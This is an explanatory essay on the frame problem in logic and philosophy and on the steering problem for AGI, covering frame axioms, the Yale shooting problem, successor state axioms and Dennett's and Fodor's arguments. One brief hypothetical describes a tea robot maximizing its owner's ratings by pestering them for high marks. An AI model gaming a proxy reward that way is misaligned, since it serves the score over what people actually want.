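# The Frame Problem and the Steering Problem as Obstacles to Artificial General Intelligence

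## What are the two problems, and what would it mean for them to block general intelligence?

John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes, who worked on making computers reason in formal logic, described the frame problem in 1969. They found that a statement of what an action changes does not establish what it leaves unchanged. Philosophers later used the name for the wider question of how any mind picks out what matters from everything it knows. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, posed the steering problem in 2014. Assuming human-level abilities are available, the problem is how to use them to build a program that is as useful as a capable person who wants to help.

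Both problems are relevant to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with roughly the full range of human cognitive abilities. But they developed in separate literatures, and no work seems to treat them together under these names.

### A robot asked to make tea

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* uses the example of a household robot whose owner asks for a cup of tea to show what the robot has to notice. The robot stores facts as sentences in a database: where the cup is, how warm the room is, how its own arms are placed, today's date, and the colour of the teapot. When it takes the cup out of the cupboard, it needs to revise the sentence about the cup's location, but the temperature and the teapot haven't changed. If a spoon was resting in the cup, the spoon has moved too, and a robot that revised only the sentence about the cup will later look for the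 spoon in the cupboard.

The robot could check every fact it holds after every movement, which works for a simple robot but is hopeless for one with anything like a human's store of knowledge. It could instead check only the relevant facts, but those depend on the task. If the robot is making tea, it matters that the cup is now within reach of the teapot, while if it is cleaning the cupboard, it matters that the cup no longer covers a patch of the shelf.

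Three different problems go by the one name here. The logical frame problem is how to describe the effects of actions in logic without writing out their many non-effects. The computational frame problem is how to work out an action's consequences without spending computation on everything it leaves unchanged. The epistemological frame problem is how a mind can tell what is relevant when anything it knows might be. An answer to one need not answer the others: the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts the logical problem as "more-or-less solved" and the other two as a live threat, at least for philosophers who think of the mind as computing over stored propositions. (The word "frame" has an unrelated use in AI as well. Marvin Minsky, another pioneer of the field, used it in the 1970s for a data structure that holds what is typical of a familiar situation, such as a birthday party, with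 slots for the particulars.)

Even if the robot had perfect judgement about cups and spoons, the steering problem would remain. An owner who asks for tea also wants it fairly soon, in a cup other than the heirloom, without a crash that wakes the baby, and with enough milk left for tomorrow's breakfast. People don't mention these wishes when they ask for tea, and most could not list them all if they tried.

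A designer could try to write down all the requirements, but would never finish. The robot could copy a person who makes good tea, but then it could do no better than that person, and copying the movements would not reveal which of them matter. Or it could maximize the mark out of ten that the owner gives each cup, but then it could score very well by pestering the owner for tens. In *The steering problem* (2014), Christiano considers the same options for an AI that has to run an academic conference and finds them all inadequate. On his account, a good human helper contributes the ability to work without oversight towards "goals that aren't precisely defined".

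The owner mentioned neither the spoon nor the milk, but the robot fails differently in each case. A robot that loses track of the spoon has failed to take a fact into account. A robot that uses up the milk may have predicted the empty carton exactly, but its goal gave it no reason to avoid that outcome.

### Classical AI and learning systems

The robot with the database uses classical AI, which stores knowledge as explicit sentence-like symbols and reasons by applying rules to them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy restricts the thought experiment to this design because the researchers who first encountered the frame problem built their programs that way, and because many philosophers suppose that human thought is also a kind of inference over stored propositions. In such a system, a person writes the facts and the rules, or at least the rules by which the program adds new facts. If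 no rule covers spoons in cups, the program has no basis for drawing conclusions about them.

In a learning system, behaviour comes mainly from parameters fitted to data or reward. Most present-day AI works this way, mostly using neural networks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes these as layers of simple connected nodes, where each connection has a strength, or "weight". When the network makes an error in training, an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the error. In an image network, the early layers may come to respond to edges and the deeper ones to faces, even though no one programmed in what an edge or a face is.

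A language model starts as such a network with weights that encode nothing useful. During pre-training, it receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next word (strictly, word fragment). The training program then computes a penalty of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the actual next word. If "on" follows "she filled the kettle and switched it", a model that gave "on" a probability of 0.9 incurs a penalty of about 0.1, and one that gave it 0.01 incurs about 4.6. The program works out how a small change to each weight would alter the penalty, shifts all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers it, and moves on to more text. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, developers repeat this over billions or trillions of examples, for weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

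Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google thinks predicting words is a special skill because doing it well takes a great deal of knowledge about the world as well as grammar, as Musser (2026) reports in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*. To predict how a story continues after someone lifts a cup with a spoon in it, a model needs something that functions as knowledge of where the spoon went. Nobody writes down a rule for this or has to list, action by action, what stays the same, so the logical frame problem does not come up in its original form.

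Most leading models are transformers, a type of network with a mechanism called attention. For each piece of text it processes, the network computes how much every other piece in front of it should count. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes attention as helping the model to focus on the "most relevant" parts of the input, and relevance is the central notion in the epistemological frame problem. However, attention applies to the text the model has been given, while what the model learned in pre-training is stored in its weights. Attention therefore does not by itself show that the problem has gone away.

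Pre-training yields a model that continues text, so it may answer a request for a tea recipe with three more requests for recipes, as a web page might. Developers make the model useful in post-training. They train it further on chosen examples of good answers and apply reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards outputs that people prefer. For mathematics or programming, they can also reward answers that a program has checked. Many recent models also learn to write out intermediate steps, a "chain of thought", before they answer. Developers then connect the model to tools such as a web browser or a memory store, which makes it an agent that can carry out a task over many steps. Most steering of present systems happens in post-training and through users' instructions. The reward in post-training, like the mark out of ten for the tea, is a proxy objective, a measurable goal that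 stands in for what people actually want.

### What counts as general intelligence

OpenAI's 2018 Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) instead requires an AGI to match or exceed the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It takes ten broad abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human intelligence based on a century of mental testing, and gives each a tenth of the total score. OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 27 percent and GPT-5 scored 57 percent, and both got zero for storing new long-term memories. Newer systems have gone well past GPT-5 since those October 2025 results, but the breakdown by ability is informative because a single total would have hidden the zero.

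That score excludes motor skills, so a system could reach 100 percent and be unable to lift a kettle. Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak proposed nearly the opposite test, in which a machine has to go into an average American home and make coffee. In *Unsocial Intelligence*, Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024) compare such definitions and argue that each one includes a judgement about which tasks matter.

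One of the choices they identify, whether to count the ability to work out which goals are worth pursuing as part of intelligence, matters a great deal for steering. Many researchers treat intelligence only as a means to whatever ends an agent has. On that view, which Blili-Hamelin and colleagues call the instrumentality thesis, a machine devoted to making as many paperclips as possible could be extremely intelligent, and giving a machine worthwhile goals is a separate job from making it intelligent. If intelligence includes the ability to choose worthwhile goals, some of the steering problem becomes part of building AGI. Steering would still be difficult, because a machine that forms its own view of what is worthwhile may come to disagree with its owner.

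*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that the psychometric definition leaves open whether prompted performance is enough, and this gap matters more for the frame problem. The tea robot example shows why the omission is serious. A system may answer "where is the spoon now?" correctly every time, but the frame problem is about whether it considers the spoon when nobody has asked. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) rejects comparison with humans altogether and proposes to measure how fast a system adapts to new tasks. That measure comes closer to the philosophers' worry, which is about situations that no designer anticipated.

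Disagreement over the definition of AGI has practical effects. In September 2026, after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker NVIDIA, declared that "AGI has arrived", and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman said "I do think we're there". The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that neither gave a definition or a test. Astra did do well on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive environments where the system must discover the goal for itself. It scored 62.7 percent in the standard set-up and 99.9 percent when the surrounding software preserved its reasoning from one step to the next. The test's makers caution that even a perfect score would not prove AGI. Musser writes that AGI arrived several years ago by some older definitions. Anyone who accepts one of those definitions has to conclude that neither problem blocked it.

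### Three senses of "obstacle"

An obstacle in principle means that no machine of a given kind could be generally intelligent. The philosopher Jerry Fodor made a claim this strong. He argued that when people decide what to believe, information from any source may turn out to be relevant. He took this to be, in the words of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a "fundamental barrier" to explaining such thinking as computation. An argument against machines that reason with stored sentences may not apply to neural networks, whereas an argument against computation as such would cover both. A single working machine of the right kind would refute the claim, though its defenders could still reply that the machine is not really general, and the dispute would again be about definitions.

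An obstacle of cost means that a generally intelligent machine is possible but takes more money, computation or time. A robot that checks its whole database whenever it moves an arm is logically possible but too slow to be useful. Hendrycks and colleagues treat the barriers to AGI as obstacles of this kind. They list abstract reasoning, an intuitive grasp of physics, spatial memory, made-up facts and continual learning, and they concluded in 2025 that these made a full AGI score unlikely within a year. They name neither the frame problem nor the steering problem. Obstacles of cost can be very large. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that developing a leading system from scratch already costs hundreds of millions of dollars. But these obstacles tend to shrink as chips and methods improve, so the evidence to look for is how they change over time.

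With an obstacle of use, people can build the machine but cannot use it for what they want. The steering problem is of this kind. Christiano separates it from a lack of computing power by imagining a box that can run any algorithm in a single step. The box would solve prediction and planning for any task that someone can state exactly, but it is still unclear how to use the box to build a program as useful as a willing human, because more computing power does not help if nobody can say what to compute. He worries that if the problem stays unsolved, society would get a great deal of whatever is easy to define, such as corporate growth, and much less of what people value for its own sake.

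Whether an obstacle to using a system also blocks AGI depends on the definition of AGI. Suppose a system has every human cognitive ability, but nobody can get it to do a job the way the client wants. It would be an AGI, or very nearly one, by the standard of Hendrycks and colleagues. They test whether a system remembers a person's preferences and corrections and applies them unprompted, so the system might lose a point or so there. It would probably fall short of the Charter's standard, because clients pay for work that meets their wishes, and a human who does that work properly would still outperform it.

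## What is the frame problem in logic, and how was it solved?

In *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy and Hayes (1969) wanted a program that decides what to do by logical proof. The program holds sentences about the world and its goal, and it carries out a course of action that it can prove will achieve the goal. It can rely only on what follows from its sentences. When people describe an action to each other, they leave out almost everything the action does not affect, but the program cannot assume that whatever is left out stays the same.

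### The situation calculus

The notation McCarthy and Hayes used is the situation calculus. A situation is the complete state of the universe at one instant. Nobody can describe a situation in full, so the program works with separate facts about it. A fluent is a property that can differ between situations, such as the colour of a block or whether it is raining in a certain place. An action leads from one situation to another, and result(a, s) stands for the situation that comes about when someone performs action a in situation s. (The original notation also names the person who acts.)

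McCarthy and Hayes ran into the frame problem while formalizing a telephone call in which the caller looks up a number in the phone book and then dials it. Their premises were that the caller has a telephone, that the other person is at home, that looking up a listed number tells the caller what it is, and that dialling the number of someone at home starts a conversation. The conversation does not follow from these premises, because looking up the number produces a new situation, and the premises do not establish that the caller still has a telephone or that the other person is still at home. McCarthy and Hayes repaired the proof by adding that looking up a number leaves both facts unchanged, and they admitted that the addition was "quite ad hoc".

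The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy has a smaller example. An object A is red and in the house. Someone paints it blue and then moves it to the garden. In the starting situation S₀:

- Colour(A, Red, S₀)
- Position(A, House, S₀)

Two effect axioms describe what the actions do, for any object x, colour c, place p and situation s:

- Colour(x, c, result(Paint(x, c), s))
- Position(x, p, result(Move(x, p), s))

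Let S₁ be the situation after the painting and S₂ the situation after the move. The first effect axiom yields Colour(A, Blue, S₁), and the second yields Position(A, Garden, S₂). Anyone would conclude that A is still blue in the garden, but Colour(A, Blue, S₂) does not follow. In classical logic, a conclusion follows only if it is true in every model of the premises, meaning every arrangement of the world that makes them true. Colour(A, Blue, S₂) fails this test because these four formulas have a model in which moving an object turns it green.

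Frame axioms rule out such models:

- Colour(x, c, s) → Colour(x, c, result(Move(x, p), s))
- Position(x, p, s) → Position(x, p, result(Paint(x, c), s))

The first axiom shows that the colour stays blue from S₁ to S₂. The second is needed to show that A was still in the house after the painting. A second object would require more axioms. McCarthy (1987) points out in *The Frame Problem Today* that painting one block doesn't change the colours of the others, so even an action that affects colour needs a frame axiom about colour.

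### The cost of frame axioms

A domain with M actions and N fluents needs almost M × N frame axioms, because most actions leave most fluents unchanged. For example, 100 actions and 500 fluents make 50,000 action-fluent pairs. If each action changes three fluents, 300 of those pairs involve a change, and the other 49,700 each need a frame axiom. The number doubles for fluents that are simply true or false, because each pair needs one axiom for when the fluent stays true and another for when it stays false. Brachman and Levesque (2005), in *Actions*, therefore put the total at about 2 × M × N.

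A designer has to think of all these axioms, and the program has to search through them. Adding a single fluent can require up to a hundred more axioms. Frame axioms can also be false in some circumstances. Gryz (2013), in *The Frame Problem in Artificial Intelligence and Philosophy*, gives the example of lifting block B off block A. This normally leaves the top of block C clear, but not if lifting B causes block D to end up on C.

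McCarthy thought there had to be a better way, because people are not conscious of large numbers of frame facts and don't recite them when they explain what an action does.

### Why classical logic cannot state the law of inertia

The natural replacement for 49,700 axioms is one general rule, the common sense law of inertia, under which a property persists unless something is known to change it. Classical logic is monotonic, meaning that adding a premise never removes a conclusion, so it can't express this rule.

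Suppose a designer writes an axiom that moving an object never changes its colour, and later remembers that someone might move an object into a pot of paint. A new axiom that moving an object into the paint changes its colour would contradict the first. The designer could rewrite the first axiom to exclude moves into a pot of paint, but then the program has to prove, for every move, that the destination is not a pot of paint. Each further exception, such as a bath of bleach, will require another rewrite, and the list of possible exceptions has no end.

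In a non-monotonic logic, a new premise can remove an old conclusion. Reiter (1978), in *On Reasoning by Default*, surveyed several kinds of such reasoning, including a "frame default" for worlds in which actions cause changes. Raymond Reiter, a computer scientist, gave it a precise logic in 1980. The rule has three parts:

- Holds(f, s) is already established.
- Holds(f, result(a, s)) is consistent with everything else the program concludes.
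- In that case, conclude Holds(f, result(a, s)).

One rule covers every fluent f and every action a. If A is blue in S₁ and nothing contradicts its being blue in S₂, then it is blue in S₂. Suppose the designer adds an axiom about the pot of paint and someone moves A into the pot. The axiom then contradicts A's still being blue, so the rule doesn't apply to that move, and nobody has to edit the rule.

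The second part is circular, because "everything else the program concludes" includes the conclusions of other defaults. Reiter dealt with this by defining an extension, which is roughly a set of conclusions such that applying every default consistent with the set produces exactly that set again. Some theories have more than one extension. In a standard example, Quakers are normally pacifists, Republicans normally are not, and Richard Nixon was both a Quaker and a Republican. One extension includes the conclusion that Nixon was a pacifist, and another includes the conclusion that he was not. Under a cautious definition, a conclusion follows from a theory only if it is in every extension, so nothing follows about whether Nixon was a pacifist, which seems right given how little the premises contain.

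McCarthy's own approach was circumscription, which minimizes abnormality. It uses a predicate Ab, where Ab(f, a, s) means that fluent f is abnormal with respect to action a in situation s. The law of inertia becomes

Holds(f, s) ∧ ¬Ab(f, a, s) → Holds(f, result(a, s))

This formula alone does not help, because the program would still have to prove that each case is not abnormal. Circumscription adds the requirement that as few cases as possible are abnormal. More exactly, it uses only minimal models, in which no case can be removed from the set of abnormal cases without violating the axioms. Its conclusions are the statements that are true in all minimal models.

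### The Yale shooting problem

For several years, researchers assumed that one of these logics would solve the frame problem, and few checked. Steve Hanks and Drew McDermott of Yale University tested the logics and found that they fail on a story with three actions. They presented the result at a conference in 1986, in *Default Reasoning, Nonmonotonic Logics, and the Frame Problem*, and published a revised version, *Nonmonotonic logics and temporal projection*, in 1987.

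A man, whom later retellings name Fred, is alive. Someone loads a gun, waits for a while, and then shoots Fred. There are four axioms:

1. Fred is alive in S₀.
2. The gun is loaded after any Load action.
3. If the gun is loaded when a Shoot action occurs, Fred is dead afterwards, and his being alive is abnormal with respect to that action.
4. A fluent that holds, and is not abnormal with respect to an action, still holds after the action.

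The situations after loading, waiting and shooting are S₁, S₂ and S₃. No axiom mentions waiting, so waiting should change nothing.

The intended model comes from making assumptions in chronological order. By axiom 2, the gun is loaded in S₁. Nothing requires Fred's being alive to be abnormal with respect to loading, so he is still alive in S₁. Nothing requires any abnormality during the wait either, so in S₂ Fred is still alive and the gun is still loaded. Axiom 3 then applies, and Fred dies. The only abnormality in this model is Fred's being alive with respect to the shot.

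But one can also reason backward from the end. Suppose Fred's being alive is *not* abnormal with respect to the shot, so he survives it. Then by axiom 3, the gun was not loaded in S₂. Since it was loaded in S₁, axiom 4 implies that its being loaded was abnormal with respect to waiting. In this model the gun becomes unloaded during the wait, though nobody touches it, and again there is only one abnormality.

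| Situation | Intended model | Unwanted model |
|---|---|---|
| S₀, at the start | Fred alive | Fred alive |
| S₁, after loading | Fred alive, gun loaded | Fred alive, gun loaded |
| S₂, after waiting | Fred alive, gun loaded | Fred alive, gun not loaded |
| S₃, after shooting | Fred dead | Fred alive |
| The one abnormality | Alive, with respect to Shoot | Loaded, with respect to Wait |

Neither model's set of abnormalities contains the other's, so both models are minimal. We can therefore conclude only that Fred is either alive or dead in S₃. Hanks and McDermott obtained the same pair of outcomes in default logic and in a third non-monotonic logic that McDermott had helped develop. Having no answer was reasonable in Nixon's case, but everyone who hears this story knows the answer.

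Hanks and McDermott argued that people prefer the model in which abnormalities come as late as possible, a criterion they credit to Yoav Shoham. The published versions of the three logics could not express a preference about time. Researchers could extend them, and Vladimir Lifschitz had already proposed a version of circumscription that could favour earlier normality over later. Hanks and McDermott objected that in such a system the preference determines the conclusions, and the logic merely restates it. They also noted that the preference is sometimes wrong. For example, if several years pass between the waiting and the shot, it is reasonable to think the gun is no longer loaded.

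In *Notes on "Temporal Reasoning and Default Logics"*, McCarthy (1986) accepted that the example raised important problems but was surprised by such general pessimism "on the small amount of evidence you have". He argued that a definite negative result would have to identify some general property of the reasoning that logic-based systems lack.

Later work mostly supports McCarthy. In *Reasoning about Action*, Vo and Foo (2011) review the repairs. Andrew Baker kept circumscription but changed which parts of the theory may vary while abnormalities are minimized, which removes the unwanted model. His version needs extra axioms and a minimization policy designed for the domain, so it is no longer the simple, general-purpose device McCarthy had hoped for. Hudson Turner kept default logic and replaced the implication in axiom 3 with a one-way rule of inference. The program may infer Fred's death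 from a loaded gun and a shot, but it may not infer from his survival that the gun was unloaded, and the unwanted model depends on that backward step.

Vo and Foo object that people sometimes need the backward step. If someone sees Fred alive after the shot, it is sensible to wonder what happened to the gun.

### Reiter's successor state axioms

Another group of researchers went back to classical logic. Andrew Haas suggested writing axioms about what could explain a change, which are called explanation closure axioms. Lenhart Schubert's *Monotonic Solution of the Frame Problem* gives an example: if a robot was holding an object and after some action is no longer holding it, the action must have been putting the object down. Opening a door is a different action, so the robot is still holding the object afterward. The same axiom covers every other action in the domain.

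In 1991, Reiter combined them with the effect axioms into a single formula for each fluent. Soutchanski (2025), in *Introduction to Situation Calculus*, goes through the construction. For a fluent F, the designer gathers every condition under which an action makes F true into one formula, γ⁺, and every condition under which an action makes F false into another, γ⁻. The designer then assumes that both collections are complete, so that nothing else can change F. The result is the successor state axiom:

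F(x, result(a, s)) ↔ γ⁺(x, a, s) ∨ (F(x, s) ∧ ¬γ⁻(x, a, s))

A fact F is true after an action if and only if the action made it true, or it was already true and the action did not make it false. In an example from Brachman and Levesque, an object is broken after an action if someone dropped it and it was fragile, if a bomb exploded next to it, or if it was already broken and the action was not a repair.

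For Colour(x, c, s), painting x the colour c makes the fluent true, and painting x any other colour d makes it false:

Colour(x, c, result(a, s)) ↔ a = Paint(x, c) ∨ (Colour(x, c, s) ∧ ¬∃d(a = Paint(x, d) ∧ d ≠ c))

Suppose the next action, in situation S₁ just after the painting, is Move(A, Garden). The action is not Paint(A, Blue), so the first alternative fails. The second holds because A was blue in S₁ and the action did not paint it another colour. A is therefore still blue in the garden, and the proof used no frame axiom.

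The method also gives the right answer for Fred. None of the effect axioms in the story makes the gun unloaded, so the two successor state axioms are

- Loaded(result(a, s)) ↔ a = Load ∨ Loaded(s)
- Alive(result(a, s)) ↔ Alive(s) ∧ ¬(a = Shoot ∧ Loaded(s))

The first implies that a gun loaded before the wait is still loaded after it, which rules out the unwanted model. The second implies that Fred is dead in S₃.

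One axiom per fluent is enough because the variable a stands for any action. The axiom for colour names only the action that affects colour, and every other action falls under the clause that leaves colour unchanged. In the domain with 100 actions and 500 fluents, the designer writes 500 successor state axioms and 100 axioms giving the conditions for performing each action, for a total of 600, compared with 100,000 frame axioms in Soutchanski's worst-case count. This comparison excludes the axioms stating that differently named actions are different, such as that Move is not Paint. There are 4,950 pairs of action names, but a program can generate these axioms from the list of names without any knowledge of the world.

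The axioms also stay manageable in length. The length of each is roughly proportional to the number of actions that affect its fluent. With three changes per action, there are 300 effects spread over 500 fluents, or fewer than one per fluent on average. If most actions affected most fluents, Reiter's method would save very little.

The method depends most on the completeness assumption. A designer who thinks of the pot of paint after writing the colour axiom has to rewrite the axiom, not just add a sentence, because the axiom already implies that only painting changes colour. A person has to make this revision when using successor state axioms, whereas a program using default logic withdraws a conclusion itself when it meets an exception.

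The method also requires each action to have one definite outcome, which excludes tossing a coin. Actions must happen one at a time and take no time, and the effect axioms must already include every indirect effect. Reiter called the method "a simple solution (sometimes)" in his paper's title, and Soutchanski attributes the "sometimes" to these limits.

### STRIPS and the rule of changing only what is listed

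Richard Fikes and Nils Nilsson had avoided the problem in a different way in 1971, in a planning program called STRIPS. A STRIPS planner usually keeps a list of the facts that are currently true. Each action has preconditions, a list of facts to delete and a list of facts to add. To represent moving A to the garden, the program deletes Position(A, House) and adds Position(A, Garden). A's colour stays on the list because the action doesn't delete it.

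McCarthy and Hayes had suggested something similar in 1969. They proposed attaching fluents to a "frame" and treating an action like an assignment statement in a programming language, which changes the variable it names and no others. The frame problem got its name from this idea. McCarthy later compared it to the co-ordinate frame in geometry and thought "persistence problem" might have been a better name. He also found the notation too rigid for a growing store of common sense knowledge.

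McDermott called the general approach the "sleeping dog" strategy because the program leaves unchanged facts alone. It helps with the computational frame problem as well as the logical one, since the work needed for an update depends on the number of facts that change, not the total number. But the approach limits what STRIPS can express. According to Vo and Foo, STRIPS often fails when facts constrain one another, actions overlap in time, or observations come in at different points.

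In STRIPS, the updating procedure carries unchanged facts forward, whereas a successor state axiom is a sentence that the program can use in proofs. This difference matters when knowledge is incomplete. Suppose all a program knows about block D is that some block is on top of it. A plain list of facts can't record this without naming the block. With successor state axioms, the program can still prove that something is on D after a robot has moved two unrelated blocks elsewhere.

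### Indirect effects and unexpected failures

The tea robot's difficulty with the spoon is an example of what logicians call the ramification problem, which is how to work out an action's indirect effects without listing them under the action. If the rule for taking the cup out of the cupboard mentions only the cup, a STRIPS planner will still record the spoon as being in the cupboard. The designer could add spoons to the rule, but would then also have to add tea bags, sugar, folded notes and anything else a cup can hold.

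It would be better to state a general law once. McCarthy and Hayes give a suitable one as an example of their notation: if x is in y and y is in z, then x is in z. If the spoon is in the cup and the cup is now in the sink, the spoon is in the sink. But when the law is combined with inertia, it does not determine where the spoon is. The spoon was in both the cup and the cupboard, and once the cup is in the sink, only one of those facts can persist. Either the spoon has moved with the cup, or it has stayed in the cupboard and is no longer in the cup. Both outcomes satisfy the law, and minimizing change does not favor the right one. The theory also needs causal information, in this case that moving a container moves its contents.

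In some domains, designers can supply such information and still let the program work out the consequences. Lifschitz's *The Dramatic True Story of the Frame Default* describes the RCS Advisor, a program that checked whether the Space Shuttle could still manoeuvre in orbit after several parts had failed. Flipping a switch directly changes only the switch's position. The effects on the rest of the shuttle's manoeuvring system follow from general rules about how that system works, and extending explanation closure to such indirect effects is not straightforward. The program's designers used Reiter's frame default instead.

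That was possible because researchers had found a way to run defaults on a computer. In the programming language Prolog, a program can treat a statement as false if it fails to prove it. In 1987, Nicole Bidoit and Christine Froidevaux showed that a Prolog rule with this kind of negation works like one of Reiter's defaults. Lifschitz gives an example in which Alice is in a room and Bob enters it. Under one rule, a person who enters the room is then in it. Under another, a person in the room stays there unless the program can show that the person is out. When asked who is in the room afterwards, Prolog returns both Bob and Alice. Later programs called answer set solvers find every stable set of conclusions for such rules, and the shuttle's planning method relied on them.

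The qualification problem concerns the conditions an action needs in order to work. McCarthy and Hayes recognized it in 1969, when they listed ways the telephone call could fail. The page with the number might be missing, the caller might be blind, someone might have inked out the number, or the other person might suddenly fall ill. The list has no end, so no axiom can exclude every difficulty by name. People starting a car check that they have the key, but they do not check whether something is blocking the tailpipe.

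Reiter's method leaves the qualification problem aside. The designer writes down the important preconditions for each action and assumes that there are no others. Vo and Foo argue that a real solution has to be non-monotonic, because a program that expects a car to start has to withdraw that expectation when the car doesn't start. They add that an action can succeed in some respects and fail in others. A shot at a man in a bulletproof jacket still makes a loud noise and empties the cartridge, so the jacket is not a reason to treat the shot as impossible. They describe the qualification problem as largely ignored, with two notable exceptions. McCarthy had conjectured in 1977 that the frame problem might be a special case of the qualification problem. If he was right, much of the work on the frame problem solved the easier part first.

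### What "more or less solved" covers

Murray Shanahan, who wrote a 1997 book on the law of inertia, calls the logical frame problem "more-or-less solved" in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. He says a full solution must handle simultaneous actions, uncertain outcomes, continuous change and indirect effects. Several existing solutions are good enough for research in logic-based AI, and researchers continue to improve them. Lifschitz is more emphatic and writes that by 2001 the frame default "had been fully exonerated". His judgement is about that one method, and he supports it with a working application. He also observes that Hanks and McDermott had never tested the method, because their version in default logic minimized abnormality and did not use Reiter's rule.

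Not everyone agrees that the frame problem has been solved. Gryz quotes Leora Morgenstern's view from 1996 that the proposed solutions "have all failed in at least one respect", and thinks that none of the fixes for the Yale shooting problem fully succeeded. Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a solution. Morgenstern's remark counts against any claim that one formalism handles every kind of action, and neither Shanahan's nor Lifschitz's account refutes it. But the original complaint was that a designer has to write tens of thousands of axioms about what does not happen, and designers no longer have to do that for a large class of domains.

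In all of these methods, a person still chooses the fluents and writes the effects or causal laws. Fodor later argued that the law of inertia depends on that choice, because if the fluents include strange enough properties, almost any action changes many things.

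## Why do philosophers think a harder problem remains?

Reiter's axioms give a program correct sentences about what each action changes. A robot with many such sentences still has to find the ones it needs in time to act. Daniel Dennett's *Cognitive Wheels* (1984) tells a story about three robots that fail to do this, and the story became the standard introduction to the frame problem among philosophers.

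### Three robots and a bomb

The first robot, R1, learns that its spare battery is in a locked room with a time bomb. The battery is on a wagon, so R1 pulls the wagon out of the room. R1 has stored the fact that the bomb is also on the wagon, but it does not infer that moving the wagon will move the bomb.

The designers then build R1D1, which deduces the consequences of a plan before it acts. R1D1 proves that pulling the wagon out will not change the colour of the walls. The bomb goes off just after R1D1 starts to prove that the wheels will turn more times than there are wheels on the wagon.

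Their last robot, R2D1, labels each consequence as relevant or irrelevant and ignores the irrelevant ones. It sits outside the room doing nothing. When the designers shout at it, it answers that it is busy ignoring thousands of consequences and has to put each one on a list, and the bomb goes off again.

R1 makes the same mistake as the tea robot that forgets the spoon. Both mistakes are examples of the ramification problem, and a law stating that moving a container moves its contents would correct them. R1D1 faces the computational frame problem. It could have that law and still fail, because it has no way to reach the conclusion about the bomb before the conclusions about the walls and the wheels.

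R2D1 is the most interesting failure because its test for relevance works. But the robot has to derive each consequence before it can test and discard it. Sheldon Chow (2013) explains in *What's the Problem with the Frame Problem?* that finding out whether information is relevant means considering it and drawing conclusions from it, which is the work the test was meant to save. Dennett quotes Minsky making a similar point about logic. An axiom can only permit further conclusions, so a program given axioms about relevance still derives all the unwanted theorems, along with new ones about their irrelevance.

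The designers could not give the robot a fixed list of relevant facts either. Gryz points out that if the battery had been on the floor, it would not matter that the bomb was on the wagon. If the air outside the room were cold enough to freeze the bomb, pulling the wagon out would be safe, so the temperature, which the robot had rightly ignored until then, would determine what it should do. In Dennett's view, an intelligent robot must be one that "genuinely ignores most of what it knows", and it can't choose what to ignore by checking everything first.

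### Why more knowledge would not help

Dennett's other example is a midnight snack. Someone who makes a turkey sandwich and pours a beer relies on many facts that hardly ever come to mind, such as that beer in the glass is no longer in the bottle and that mayonnaise does not dissolve knives. Dennett infers that people use these facts anyway, because the same person would stop if told that the turkey was poisoned. They would also be surprised to find the glass glued to the shelf, which they could be only if they had expected something else.

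Dennett argued that the frame problem would remain even if we solved the old problem of induction, which is how past experience justifies expectations about the future. The philosopher James Fetzer later disagreed, arguing that the frame problem is just one case of induction. In Dennett's example, R1D1 has solved induction and knows the exact probability of every effect of its plan. It believes with probability 0.7864 that the wheels will make an audible noise, with probability 0.999996 that there will be no live elephants in the room, and with probability 0.997 that the bomb will stay on the wagon as it moves. The robot still has to find the belief about the bomb before time runs out.

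The argument seems right to separate having knowledge from being able to get at it when it matters. Researchers had tried to provide that access by storing stereotypes, such as Minsky's frames and Roger Schank's "scripts", which describe how a familiar event usually goes. A program with a restaurant script considers the menu and the bill and assumes the rest. Dennett thought such programs did well as long as events followed the script. When events did not, the programs could not recover, and a designer had to add the new case by hand. The designer had in effect solved the relevance problem in advance, but only for situations he or she foresaw.

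### Fodor's argument against computation

Dennett thought the problem was unsolved and faced everyone who wants to explain thinking. Fodor drew a stronger conclusion. In *The Modularity of Mind* (1983), he distinguished specialized mental systems, which he called modules, from the general processes people use to think and decide what to believe.

Modules are "encapsulated": they can use only a restricted stock of information. Chow illustrates this with the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two lines of equal length look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends. They still look unequal to someone who has just measured them, because the visual system has no access to the measurement. But this restriction also means that the visual system has little information to search through.

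Deciding what to believe is an unencapsulated process, with no advance limit on what information may be relevant. In Chow's example, the seemingly irrelevant result of a football match is good evidence about whether there is beer in a friend's fridge if the friend's team played tonight and the friend drinks too much whenever it wins. Fodor calls this property isotropy and compares it with the way scientists confirm theories. The motion of falling objects on Earth turned out to be relevant to the motion of the planets, and nobody could have known that before doing the physics.

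Scientists also judge a hypothesis by how it fits with everything else they accept. They ask whether it makes the overall theory simpler and how much of the existing theory they would have to give up. Fodor thinks ordinary belief works this way too. If so, simplicity and relevance are global properties, which a belief has only in relation to many other beliefs.

Fodor understands computation as working on local properties. Richard Samuels, in *Classical Computational Models*, compares it to multiplication as children learn it at school. A pupil follows rules about the shapes and positions of the digits and need not think about what numbers are. Roman numerals would require different rules, although the numbers would be the same. Similarly, a program that handles the sentence "The spoon is in the cup" responds to the sentence's form, which is the same in every database. The sentence's importance,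 however, depends on the task and on what else is in the database.

Fodor's argument then runs as follows:

1. People decide what to believe quickly and fairly well, and in doing so they respond to global properties such as relevance and simplicity.
2. A computational process responds only to the local, formal properties of symbols.
3. Such a process could take account of a global property only by working through the whole system of beliefs, which would take far too long.
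4. Therefore, computation cannot explain how people decide what to believe.

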